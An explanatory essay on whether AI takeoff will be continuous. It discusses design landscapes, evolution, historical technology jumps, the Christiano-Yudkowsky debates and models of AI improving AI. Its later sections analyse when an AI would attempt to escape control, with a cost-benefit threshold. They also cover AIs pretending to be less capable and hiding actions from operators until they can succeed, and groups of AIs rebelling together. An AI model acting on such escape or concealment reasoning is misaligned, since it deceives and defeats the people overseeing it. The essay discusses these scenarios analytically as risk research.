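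Ruthenis argues that language models have an enormous stock of ready-made concepts but can't make new ones. If someone tells a model that a made-up word equals −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, it answers 2. On this view, the model adapts to the new word by filling a slot in a procedure for handling variables that it learned in training. Ruthenis thinks higher-level procedures handle whole kinds of mathematics, philosophy or literary analysis, and together cover nearly everything people ask.

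The argument allows for a delay between acquiring the mechanism and seeing its effects. Humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time before they built cities. A new AI system might likewise acquire the mechanism while still acting mostly from older habits, and researchers could easily miss the change. Ruthenis also worries that developers now train such large models that the first one with the mechanism would quickly become superhuman.

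A commenter agreed that universality might be binary but didn't expect a jump, because universality could appear when gradual trends pass a threshold. For example, the variety of a model's skills might increase steadily until the model could handle anything. The connected networks in biological landscapes behave like this. A path across the landscape either exists or doesn't, but the connected patches grow measurably well before the path appears.

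Turing-completeness is a poor model for a jump in usefulness. Some very simple systems are Turing-complete but far too slow for any practical task. Real computers, strictly speaking, aren't Turing-complete because their memory is finite, but this doesn't matter in practice. A computer's usefulness depends mostly on its speed, memory and software, all of which improve gradually.

Ruthenis can reply that a mind able to extend its own concepts no longer needs outside help to improve, and so differs in kind from a faster computer. The commenter accepted that a new feedback loop might begin with such a mind, but saw no reason for it to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping people build better AI.

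The claim is also hard to test, as Ruthenis acknowledged in the discussion. Developers could train a model on everything people knew up to some date and check whether it can make later discoveries. If those discoveries came only a few years later, the model might succeed by combining known ideas from distant fields, since it was trained on all of them and no human has read them all. If they came eighty years later, most people would fail too. The commenter suggested removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that first inspired it. That would be a better test, because the developers would know in advance which concepts were missing.

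### From apes to humans

Many people who expect a jump argue by analogy with human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Chimpanzees still use simple tools, while humans have landed vehicles on Mars. If a modest biological change made a species so much more powerful, a modest change to an AI design might do the same.

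The computer scientist Paul Christiano answered this in a 2018 essay on the speed of takeoff. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that evolution selects for reproductive success in the current environment, not for intelligence or technology. Abilities that matter for technology could therefore stay undeveloped for millions of years, then improve quickly once they began to affect survival. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should make the intermediate improvements that evolution did not select for.

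Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly because of years of related mathematics. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but the jump would mark when the physicist started trying and would be very little evidence about whether algebra has to be learned suddenly.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that the answer is incomplete. Evolution moves in small steps, so if a few of them produced a huge change in ability, the landscape of intelligence must have some cliffs, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers also don't select for intelligence directly, because they have no good measure of it and use narrower tests. A reader replied that evolution may have wandered the landscape until it began to favour intelligence, then climbed an ordinary slope at a pace that looks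 sudden only compared with the rest of its history. The reader concluded that human evolution provides little evidence about AI in either direction.

Christiano's answer needs one more assumption, that evolution could have produced culture gradually if it had selected for culture from the start. Richard Ngo, who has written about AI risk, examined this in 2020 and gave it only moderate confidence. Culture may become valuable quite suddenly as other abilities improve. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes down a chain of 1/(1 − p) learners on average before someone gets it wrong:

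| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain, so a small improvement in memory or attention could greatly increase how much a group knows. Ngo also considered that evolution may have neglected culture because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, so it is hard for selection on individuals to favor the first steps.

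Ngo doubted that people would reliably avoid such oversights. Researchers who want useful systems can still spend a long time pursuing the wrong approach. For example, many AI researchers turned away from neural networks after Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple ones in 1969, and the field took decades to recover.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the cells in the brains of many species and found that a human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. Pope likewise thinks human brains probably differ in design from other primates' brains mainly in scale. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of the difference in ability, comparing the two species gives us evidence about scale rather than about a missing design idea. AI developers have already increased scale by far more than a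 factor of three.

But this finding doesn't refute Byrnes, who thinks the important algorithm is in the cortex, which chimpanzees also have. On his view, evolution found that algorithm long before humans appeared, and AI researchers still haven't. The finding counts only against people who think the key to general intelligence evolved in the last few million years.

Much of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees came from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, rather than from brains. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for more than 95% of that time nobody farmed, wrote or smelted metal, let alone built rockets or computers. A lone human with no education would have much less of an advantage over a chimpanzee.

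Language models already receive most of that knowledge in training, so AI shouldn't get a second jump from it. In a later exchange, Ruthenis argued instead that if a new architecture supplied the ability that language models lack, the new system could use the existing knowledge and skip the centuries that people needed. Both inferences are sound, and which one applies depends on whether a large ability is still missing.

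### Could evolution have found a needle?

As Yudkowsky's argument from natural selection implied, evolution could hardly have found an isolated design. It keeps a change only if the change helps at the time or does no serious harm, so human intelligence probably lies at the end of a long series of designs that were each good enough to survive. One reader argued against Byrnes that if every step toward the human brain was useful in itself, the brain's algorithm shouldn't be worthless until the last piece is in place.

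Engineers may not follow a path even if one exists. Another reader pointed out that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked. Someone who takes a modern steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. People who reverse-engineer the brain could be in the same position, and their missing gear could be any part they leave until last.

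The argument from evolution has a more basic weakness, which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it did, however unlikely it was. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a hundred if the landscape is smooth, and on one in 10²⁰ if it is close to a needle in a haystack. If the universe has far more than 10²⁰ such planets, someone will be asking the question in either case, so we can't infer from our own existence which kind of landscape is real. In the extreme case, our ancestors might have needed dozens of lucky mutations at once, and Earth would be one of the rare planets where that happened.

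Philosophers disagree about how strong this effect is. On one approach, we should reason as if we were a random member of all the observers that actually exist, and the two landscapes stay equally likely if they started that way. On another, we should favour hypotheses under which there are more observers. The odds then shift towards the smooth landscape by a factor of 10¹⁸, and the argument from evolution is barely weakened.

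Other species provide evidence that depends less on this choice. Crows, elephants and octopuses all solve problems and learn flexibly, and the last ancestor we share with octopuses was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses didn't have to become clever for us to exist, so their intelligence suggests that evolution can produce a good deal of intelligence repeatedly through gradual improvement. None of these species developed science, though, so this evidence doesn't cover the step that people most want to know about.

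### The pit of generality

In a 2021 written exchange with Yudkowsky, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, tried to restate Yudkowsky's view as a claim about the shape of the landscape. Tallinn pictured a "pit of generality" in a landscape where lower ground is better, as in the error landscapes of neural networks. A system that comes close enough to the edge falls in and keeps improving until it is catastrophically powerful.

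A pit differs from a needle because the designs around it lead into it, so a developer only has to cross its edge somewhere, not hit the bottom. This is closer to a critical threshold, and it would allow the best designs to be connected to the ones developers are improving now.

Yudkowsky separated two claims that the picture combined. He was very confident that a sufficiently able system could climb to superintelligence. He placed the threshold for this climb, the "edge", not far above human ability and perhaps below it. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could probably have crossed it if he'd had access to his own source code and could test changed copies of himself. Yudkowsky was less sure that there would be a period before the edge when ability grew quickly just because developers increased computation or training time. He and Tallinn settled on "slide" for this period, with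 the "fall" coming after the edge. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or a couple of years, and he didn't expect the fall to take years.

Tallinn accepted much of this but wondered why humans had stopped at the edge. He argued that the edge can't be extremely sharp, because our species has existed for at least ten thousand generations without evolving much further into the pit. AI also took decades to cross the human range in board games, and von Neumann, who was far more capable than most people, never took over the world. Yudkowsky replied that evolution may have run out of easy improvements or of reasons to select for them. He called AlphaGo's single loss to the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff, since a program that had passed straight through the human range would have won every game.

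He also conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate with Hanson. He compared GPT-3 to a paper aeroplane, a crude flying machine that evolution could not build. GPT-3's existence supported Christiano's claim that people would find intermediate designs that evolution had missed. Yudkowsky still doubted that such designs would transform the economy before something much more powerful replaced them.

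### What would count as evidence?

People who believe in a hidden peak and people who don't should expect different things from AI research:

| What to watch | If a far higher peak is hidden | If today's hill is the main one |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on long, open-ended projects | they level off, even with more computation | they keep improving |
| Small systems that learn in other ways | one pulls ahead with little data or computation | they lag, or help most when combined with language models |
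| Theories of the cortex | one leads to a program that learns a wide range of tasks | they describe methods that AI already uses |
| New fields of knowledge | language models can use them but not create them | language models create them |

On the first row, the evidence since 2025 counts against Byrnes. He expected the limits of language models to become apparent quite soon, and thought existing human knowledge was a natural ceiling for them. Leading models have since solved open problems in mathematics and physics. But these successes are mostly in work whose answers can be checked, and the models in Hong's tests still performed worse than a competent employee. If an AI system founded and built a company without human help, that would be much stronger evidence against his view, because Byrnes named that test himself.

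The same results also count against Ruthenis's theory, though less directly. A model might solve an old problem by cleverly combining known ideas, but recombination would be a difficult way to explain a model that founded a productive new field, with concepts that specialists found they needed. If every success counts as recombination, the theory no longer predicts anything about what language models can do.

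A better design seems most plausible for learning from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while Merrill and colleagues trained their hybrid model on up to 6 trillion pieces of text, about 60,000 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see, touch and act, and evolution prepared their brains. Still, if a small system learned language from only as many words as a child hears, and could then teach itself unrelated skills, that would be a clear sign that good designs also exist elsewhere in the landscape. Developers could look for such signs early by measuring how fast a new method improves with scale, even while it remains worse than a language model.

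No result from today's designs can rule out a much better one. But if improving AI systems can propose and test large numbers of unfamiliar learning methods, the probability f of finding such a design, if one exists, will rise much faster than it did when people did all the searching. A few years of wide, unsuccessful searching would then be far stronger evidence against such a design than the decades of failure so far. If the search succeeded, it would show that Byrnes was right that the design existed, though he was wrong about who would find it.

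## What does the shape of the landscape imply for the continuity of takeoff?

A smooth landscape doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff. The pace of progress also depends on how fast developers move through the landscape and how far they go in each step.

### Slope and search speed

Let P be the performance of the best system and x the number of improvements developers have made to its design. The slope of the landscape is how much performance each improvement adds, and the search speed is how many improvements developers make per year. Multiplying the two gives the rate of progress:

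dP/dt = dP/dx × dx/dt

Suppose 120 points separate a system of roughly human ability from one far beyond it, and each improvement adds one point. Researchers who make one improvement a month take ten years to cross the gap, while AI systems that make one a day take about four months. Both go through the same 120 designs in the same order. Takeoff is continuous in both cases, because no improvement adds more than one point, but it is about thirty times as fast with the AI systems.

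On a landscape with a cliff, one improvement might add 61 points and 59 others one point each. The table compares the two landscapes at both search speeds, counting 30 days as a month:

| Landscape | Improvements | Time to cross the gap | Largest gain from one improvement | Largest gain in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even slope | one a month | 10 years | 1 | 1 |
| Even slope | one a day | 4 months | 1 | 30 |
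| One cliff | one a month | 5 years | 61 | 61 |
| One cliff | one a day | 2 months | 61 | 90 |

Someone who checked the score once a month would see large jumps in three of the four cases, so they would have to measure the gain from each improvement to tell whether the landscape has a cliff.

Capability can also jump on a smooth landscape if developers take large steps. A company that trains one network and then another with a thousand times as much computation skips every size in between, even if a scaling law correctly predicts how well the intermediate networks would have performed. Christiano gave a similar explanation for AlphaGo in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought Go programs improved sharply because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. On that account, the search changed more than the landscape did. He expected fewer such jumps in an industry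 that already spends heavily on every promising approach.

Popular definitions of takeoff often measure only its speed. The research group AI Impacts lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Any of these could be continuous, though people often confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress, as *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath and warns against assuming that one requires the other.

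The researcher Tom Davidson has estimated the length of takeoff without assuming a jump. He calculated how long effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would take to grow from the amount needed to train an AI that can do 20% of tasks to the amount needed to train one that can do all of them. His middle estimates were a gap of about 3,000-fold between those amounts and 20-fold annual growth, which give a takeoff of about three years. Takeoff would take six months with a tenfold gap and hundredfold annual growth, or 16 years with a hundred-million-fold gap and threefold annual growth.

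### Does a slightly worse version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years, so even this slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in world output.

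His test measures speed, and a continuous takeoff can fail it. Suppose that world output grows by 3%, 12%, 48% and 192% in successive years. The growth rate quadruples every year, with no break in the trend. But even if output also grew by 3% the year before, it rises by only 76% in the four years before the one in which it nearly triples. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes another way this can happen, in which AI grows for years while still too small a part of the economy to affect the total. For example, if AI starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year while the rest stays the same size, total output rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third.

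Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would have almost as much effect on the world. Investors would also have reason to fund the weaker version first. If it is worth spending a certain sum on an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could transform it. Christiano thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

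In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that technologies have precursors but denied that the precursors must be nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Fermi's reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but it produced hardly any power at that point. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. A precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might therefore have far less than 95% of the effect.

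The reply can be written as a longer chain:

change in impact per year = impact per point of ability × ability per improvement × improvements per year

The landscape determines only the middle term. A steep rise in the first term can turn gradual gains in ability into a sudden change in the world. Yudkowsky thought such a rise was likely because law and bureaucracy would keep AI from doing much for the economy until it was powerful enough to get around them. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes years. *AGI is not a milestone* also predicts that AGI will have no immediate impact, but on the grounds that no particular level of capability has special significance.

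Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered. He said few people had worked on the problem because the first version promised so little profit. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, summarised his view as saying that AI has already had its first flight, in systems such as early language models. On this view, the dangerous systems would correspond to later aircraft, which came after much more investment. Yudkowsky thought AGI itself was the first flight and hadn't happened yet.

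The history of flying supports part of each view. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and a crossing took about 1,600 miles. Aircraft kept getting faster before they could fly that far, so the first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean therefore showed sixteen years of improvement as a single jump, although someone following both the speed and the range of aircraft could have anticipated it.

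The evidence since 2021 mostly supports Christiano on where AI stands in this history. General systems already do many kinds of paid work, and they have improved gradually over many versions. Yudkowsky's comparison still applies if improving language models won't lead to the most capable systems and the different design that would has yet to be built.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would distinguish their views. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world output grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky put the chance of a computer proof before AI ended the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it came later. The proof that AI helped to produce in November 2026 came before any such growth. If it counts as automated, it favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2,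 which would raise an undecided person's credence in that view from 50% to between 55% and 66%. This is weak evidence about takeoff, because both had warned that formal mathematics might be unusually easy for AI.

They also disagreed about how much single ideas would improve AI. Christiano said he would be surprised by an innovation that helped more than quadrupling computation. The transformer had exceeded that when it appeared, by about 100 times on one translation test and 10 times on another, but he expected such large gains to become rarer as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more of them than Christiano did. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

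### How often has technology jumped?

The most systematic evidence on Christiano's historical claim is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused jumps, chose measures of progress for each, and collected historical data. It compared each new data point with an extrapolation of the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years of progress. For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

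AI Impacts called a jump of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation. In 21 case studies covering 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more. But only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures |
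| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per unit of weight |
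| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | temperature of superconduction |

About a third of the trends contained such a jump, and such jumps made up roughly one in 70 new data points. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so these figures are a loose upper limit for technology in general. Neither of their AI cases jumped by ten years. These were the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the boom in deep learning. The data for AlexNet went back only two years.

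The number of jumps researchers find depends on which curve they extrapolate. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships of the period had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The same problem arises with AI, since several curves fit its recent progress about equally well.

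Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a useful comparison for a hidden design. For decades the highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly, and physicists thought their best theory ruled out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers discovered the first of a new family of superconductors, which worked at around 30 kelvin, only modestly above the trend. A year later another member of the family worked at over 90. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but it gave people only about a year's warning.

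The trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in a given five-year period is about 0.5%. But jumps depend on how far research moves through the landscape, not on how much time passes. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, five years would bring 50 years' worth of progress, and the chance would be about 5%. The low historical rate is therefore weaker evidence against a jump during a period of very fast research.

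Participants in the 2021 debate disagreed about whether bridges and ships are evidence about AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky, argued that whether a powerful undiscovered algorithm exists is a fact about computation, which the history of bridges can't affect. Carl Shulman replied that history, including the history of computer science, shows how rarely a single idea produces a huge gain when many people are searching. He thought AI could dramatically speed up its own development, but that expecting a rare algorithmic leap at the same moment meant assuming a second unlikely event. Experiments on neural networks are more direct evidence about the landscape of AI, but most of them cover known designs. For designs nobody has tried, the general record of invention is still a reasonable starting point.

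### Is general AI a special case?

A low base rate matters less if there is something unusual about general AI. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group reviewed eleven arguments for a jump and found none of them convincing, though it considered the question open. Several of the arguments don't concern the design landscape:

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' answer | What the argument depends on |
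|---|---|---|
| Intelligence may be one simple algorithm | people have found many simple things, and jumps are still rare | landscape |
| The first AGI may already be very capable | an important new ability would show up as a jump in some older measure, which is rare | landscape |
| Developers can quickly make many copies of an AGI | the copies would replace many copies of slightly worse software | landscape, because copying only magnifies an existing jump |
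| By the time AI matches people at every skill, it will far exceed them at some | people can use AI for parts of a job before it can do the whole | how people use AI |
| A small gain in ability may make AI far more valuable | developers will spend more to get it, so its cost will rise too | how people use AI |
| AI will improve AI | feedback loops are common and very rarely become dominant | feedback |

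AI Impacts uses guns to illustrate the point about cost. In its example, the best guns fire at 100 metres per second, but a gun that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one just below that speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. The speed of guns might then jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons similarly had thousands of times the explosive power of earlier bombs of the same weight, but weren't clearly cheaper for the damage they did.

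This answer assumes that developers know where the threshold is. If nobody expects a modest improvement to make AI far more useful, nobody will have spent extra money to reach it, and the gain will come as a surprise. The answer about feedback is also weak, since it relies only on how other feedback loops have behaved. AI Impacts says that quantitative models showing very fast growth could make the argument from feedback strong.

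### A toy model of an AI searching for better AI

niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, simulated an AI that searches a landscape of algorithms and turns itself into the best one it finds. Each point stands for an algorithm, and its height for how good that algorithm is at searching. The program sets the heights with a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges. At every step, the AI's resources grow by 0.1%, it moves uphill if a neighbour is better, and it then checks every point within a certain distance. A more intelligent AI can search farther.

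In a four-dimensional landscape with 65 positions along each side, an intelligence of 100 lets the AI search ten positions in each direction, or about 1% of the landscape. An intelligence of 1,600 lets it search 40 positions in each direction, which is enough to cover the whole landscape from the middle. An AI on a low peak may stay there for a long time while its growing resources slowly widen the search. Once a higher peak comes within reach, the AI moves there immediately and can then search much farther.

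niplav ran the simulation for 2,048 steps on each of 14 landscapes. Nine of the runs had jumps after the first step: four had one, four had two, and one had three. In one run, a single jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. Growth in resources alone would have multiplied its intelligence by less than eight over the whole run. Jumps seemed to be larger and later in larger landscapes, although the run with the most dimensions had only early, medium-sized ones.

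The jumps require both a rugged landscape and growing search power. If its search power stayed fixed, the AI would remain on the first peak from which it couldn't find a higher one. It would never have to wait for a better algorithm to come within reach if there were no separate peaks, so the result doesn't apply to a landscape where small improvements keep working, which is closer to what researchers have found for neural networks.

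niplav lists many other weaknesses. Real algorithms probably don't form a grid, and most of them should have no intelligence at all, whereas the mountain-drawing method gives neighbouring points similar heights and almost never gives a zero. The simulated AI searches the same ground repeatedly and can't rule out whole regions by reasoning. The largest landscape had only 43 million points, and each landscape had a single run. The model shows how a self-improving search can jump, but its 9 in 14 is not an estimate of how likely real AI is to do so.

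### When AI improves AI

Feedback can produce explosive growth even on a smooth landscape. In a chain reaction that starts with one fission and has a multiplication factor k, the expected number of fissions after 10,000 generations is k¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That is about 0.00005 when k = 0.999 and about 22,000 when k = 1.001, so raising k by 0.2% multiplies the result by nearly 500 million. Yudkowsky used this comparison to argue against Christiano, who claimed that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted that order but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

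Christiano answered that human researchers are already improving AI. AI's contribution starts small but grows faster than theirs. When it overtakes theirs, the two are about equal, so AI research should be moving at roughly a human pace, with each doubling taking about a year instead of seconds. After that, each doubling might take half as long as the last, going from 12 months to six to three. The first five doublings would take just over 23 months, and the sixth less than two weeks. Growth would be continuous, but by the end it would be too fast for people to follow.

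Christiano allowed that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then started doing so after it had become very capable. The search would suddenly speed up even though the design landscape had not changed.

Researchers now call the most discussed version a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more computer chips. Its course depends mainly on a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. If research speed is proportional to the efficiency of the software, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

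| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

Every row describes a smooth curve that ends with software about a thousand times as efficient. The landscape still matters because r depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. But r reflects the average slope over a long distance, so we can't tell whether it is above or below 1 from evidence that the landscape has no cliffs.

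In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large and fast such an explosion would be. Their model depends on r, on how much full automation would initially speed up research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their range for r runs from well below 1 to well above it, so these probabilities mostly reflect uncertainty about the returns to AI research.

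A shortage of chips could weaken the feedback, because researchers test most new ideas by training networks. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips might make much less than ten times the progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four leading AI companies. One way of fitting the data implied that extra research labour could make up for scarce computation, while another, which allowed for the growing size of leading models, implied that it couldn't.

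Work that AI can't yet do also limits the speed. Suppose AI does its share of research 50 times as fast as people, and people have to do the rest:

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 34 times |
| 100% | 50 times |

Most of the gain in research speed comes from automating the last tenth of the work, even though AI's ability may improve no faster during that stage than before. In the METR tests that Newsroom America reported, models failed to design useful new ways of evaluating AI, so choosing good experiments may be among the last tasks AI learns. If so, research may speed up only moderately for years and then become several times faster within a short period.

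## Does a smooth landscape guarantee warning shots?

On a smooth landscape, weak general systems come before strong ones, so it is tempting to expect a small AI disaster before any large one. People could then learn from the small one in time. But a warning shot is only useful if four things happen:

- Developers build general systems that are too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Someone runs those systems where they can do harm.
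- The systems misbehave, and people notice.
- People respond before much stronger systems arrive.

The shape of the landscape determines only whether the weak systems exist. Suppose they are certain to exist, and each of the other three things on the list has a 70% chance of happening if everything before it has happened. The chance of a useful warning is then 0.7³, or about 34%.

A smooth landscape gives people more chances to see a warning shot, because it produces many weak systems. If 20 successive systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a visible incident, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But the chances may not be independent, and if all 20 systems hold back for the same reason, there will be no incident. The 20 systems could also arrive within a few weeks, since continuous progress can be fast.

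A weak system also can't give much warning if nobody lets it do anything important. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought that regulation would hold many systems back, and that developers might hide an early ability that was too weak to achieve much but would attract unwelcome attention. But a system can do harm before release, because it may have access to tools and networks during training and testing.

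### The argument for early warnings

People who expect continuous progress often argue that developers could deal with dangerous systems as they appear. They expect that no new AI would be more powerful than all the earlier ones combined, including those that developers use to monitor it. Other AIs should therefore try and fail to turn against their developers before any succeeds, and developers can use those failures to correct later systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Christiano also thinks people would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and to get governments involved.

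In *takes on takeoff*, the AI researcher Leo Gao worries mainly that safety methods that work before a jump in capability may stop working after it. Success with the earlier systems could give developers a false sense of security. Methods in which each AI supervises a slightly smarter one would also fail if the next AI were much smarter.

Gao adds that a jump could mean the first warning shot comes only shortly before people lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe, or even afterward.

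Continuous progress avoids these problems, but the argument for early warnings also assumes that weak systems will attempt things they can't get away with. A system that expects to fail has a good reason to behave well and wait.

### How behaviour can jump

Suppose that an AI would gain B by escaping human control, and would lose C if it tried and failed, because its developers would shut it down or retrain it. If its chance of success is p, trying is worthwhile when

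p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Now let p rise smoothly as AI becomes more capable. Below the threshold, the AI never tries. Once p is just above the threshold, it tries at the first opportunity. People get a warning only if that attempt fails:

| Loss from failing, compared with the gain from succeeding | The AI first tries when its chance of success is | Chance that the first attempt fails |
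|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as large | 10% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 1% |

Capability rises just as smoothly in every row, but in the last row there is almost certainly no failed attempt. Heavier penalties for failure make a calculating AI wait longer, which reduces both attempts and warnings.

Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will come before one that can hide everything, though perhaps only two hours before. He expected the earlier AI to do nothing wrong, because it won't want its operators to catch it. He also expected people to misread earlier signs. A weaker AI that partly understands its situation will avoid some of the things its operators object to, and they will probably be pleased with its good behavior.

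Astral Codex Ten illustrates the waiting strategy with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If the AI thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less capable. To outsiders, progress would seem slow and then suddenly jump, even though the AI's actual ability had grown smoothly.

An AI may also try to escape control before it is likely to succeed. A model that its developers will soon replace loses little by failing, unless it expects later models to share its goals. An AI may also overestimate its chances. If it expects to succeed 90% of the time but would succeed only 20% of the time, its first attempt will usually fail. And an agent (an AI that takes actions by itself) can do harm without trying to escape control, for example by breaking a rule to finish a task. Careless agents like this should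 produce the most warnings, but we may learn little from those warnings about an AI that waits until it is likely to succeed.

A model's behaviour can also change suddenly even when the model isn't acting strategically. In one of Gao's scenarios, a model's concepts drift away from human ones as it grows, and past some threshold the mismatch makes it deceptive. In another, a technique that never worked in small networks starts to work in large ones and produces systems that think differently. Many techniques fail in small networks, and nobody can tell in advance which of them will do this, so the early failures aren't a useful warning.

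Groups of AIs could change suddenly too. Suppose companies know that their AIs have bad goals, but no single AI is strong enough to take over. The AIs mostly follow instructions, so each company can make a lot of money by using more of them, and each one adds only a little risk. Eventually the AIs may be strong enough to take over together, and those that had no reason to rebel alone may then all rebel at once.

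### Would people respond?

Yudkowsky argued that the public response to events can also be discontinuous, and gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. He thought there might have been a smaller attack beforehand, but that the world's response to it would clearly not have been a smaller version of the 2001 response.

History supports him here. In 1993, a truck bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people, and the US government responded mainly with arrests and trials. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000, and the United States was at war in Afghanistan within a month. After the first attack, officials who wanted much stronger security measures would have had trouble getting them, although the World Trade Center was a target both times.

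Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that warning shots from AI probably wouldn't change much. He compared them to the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have persuaded governments to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more dangerous or infectious) but hadn't after two years. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2021 that the world was alarmed about the virus but wasn't rushing to build more vaccine factories. He thought people who worry about AI tend to imagine everyone else reacting to a disaster as they would.

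In May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That delay may be acceptable for some risks, but it is very long for a technology that changes substantially every few months.

Even people who respond quickly may not know how to remove the danger. Developers whose models keep failing a safety test can fix each failure separately without finding the cause, until a model passes by exploiting a gap in the test. Yudkowsky expected that developers who recognised the early signs and stopped still wouldn't be able to make their AI safe, and that someone else would then go ahead.

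### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

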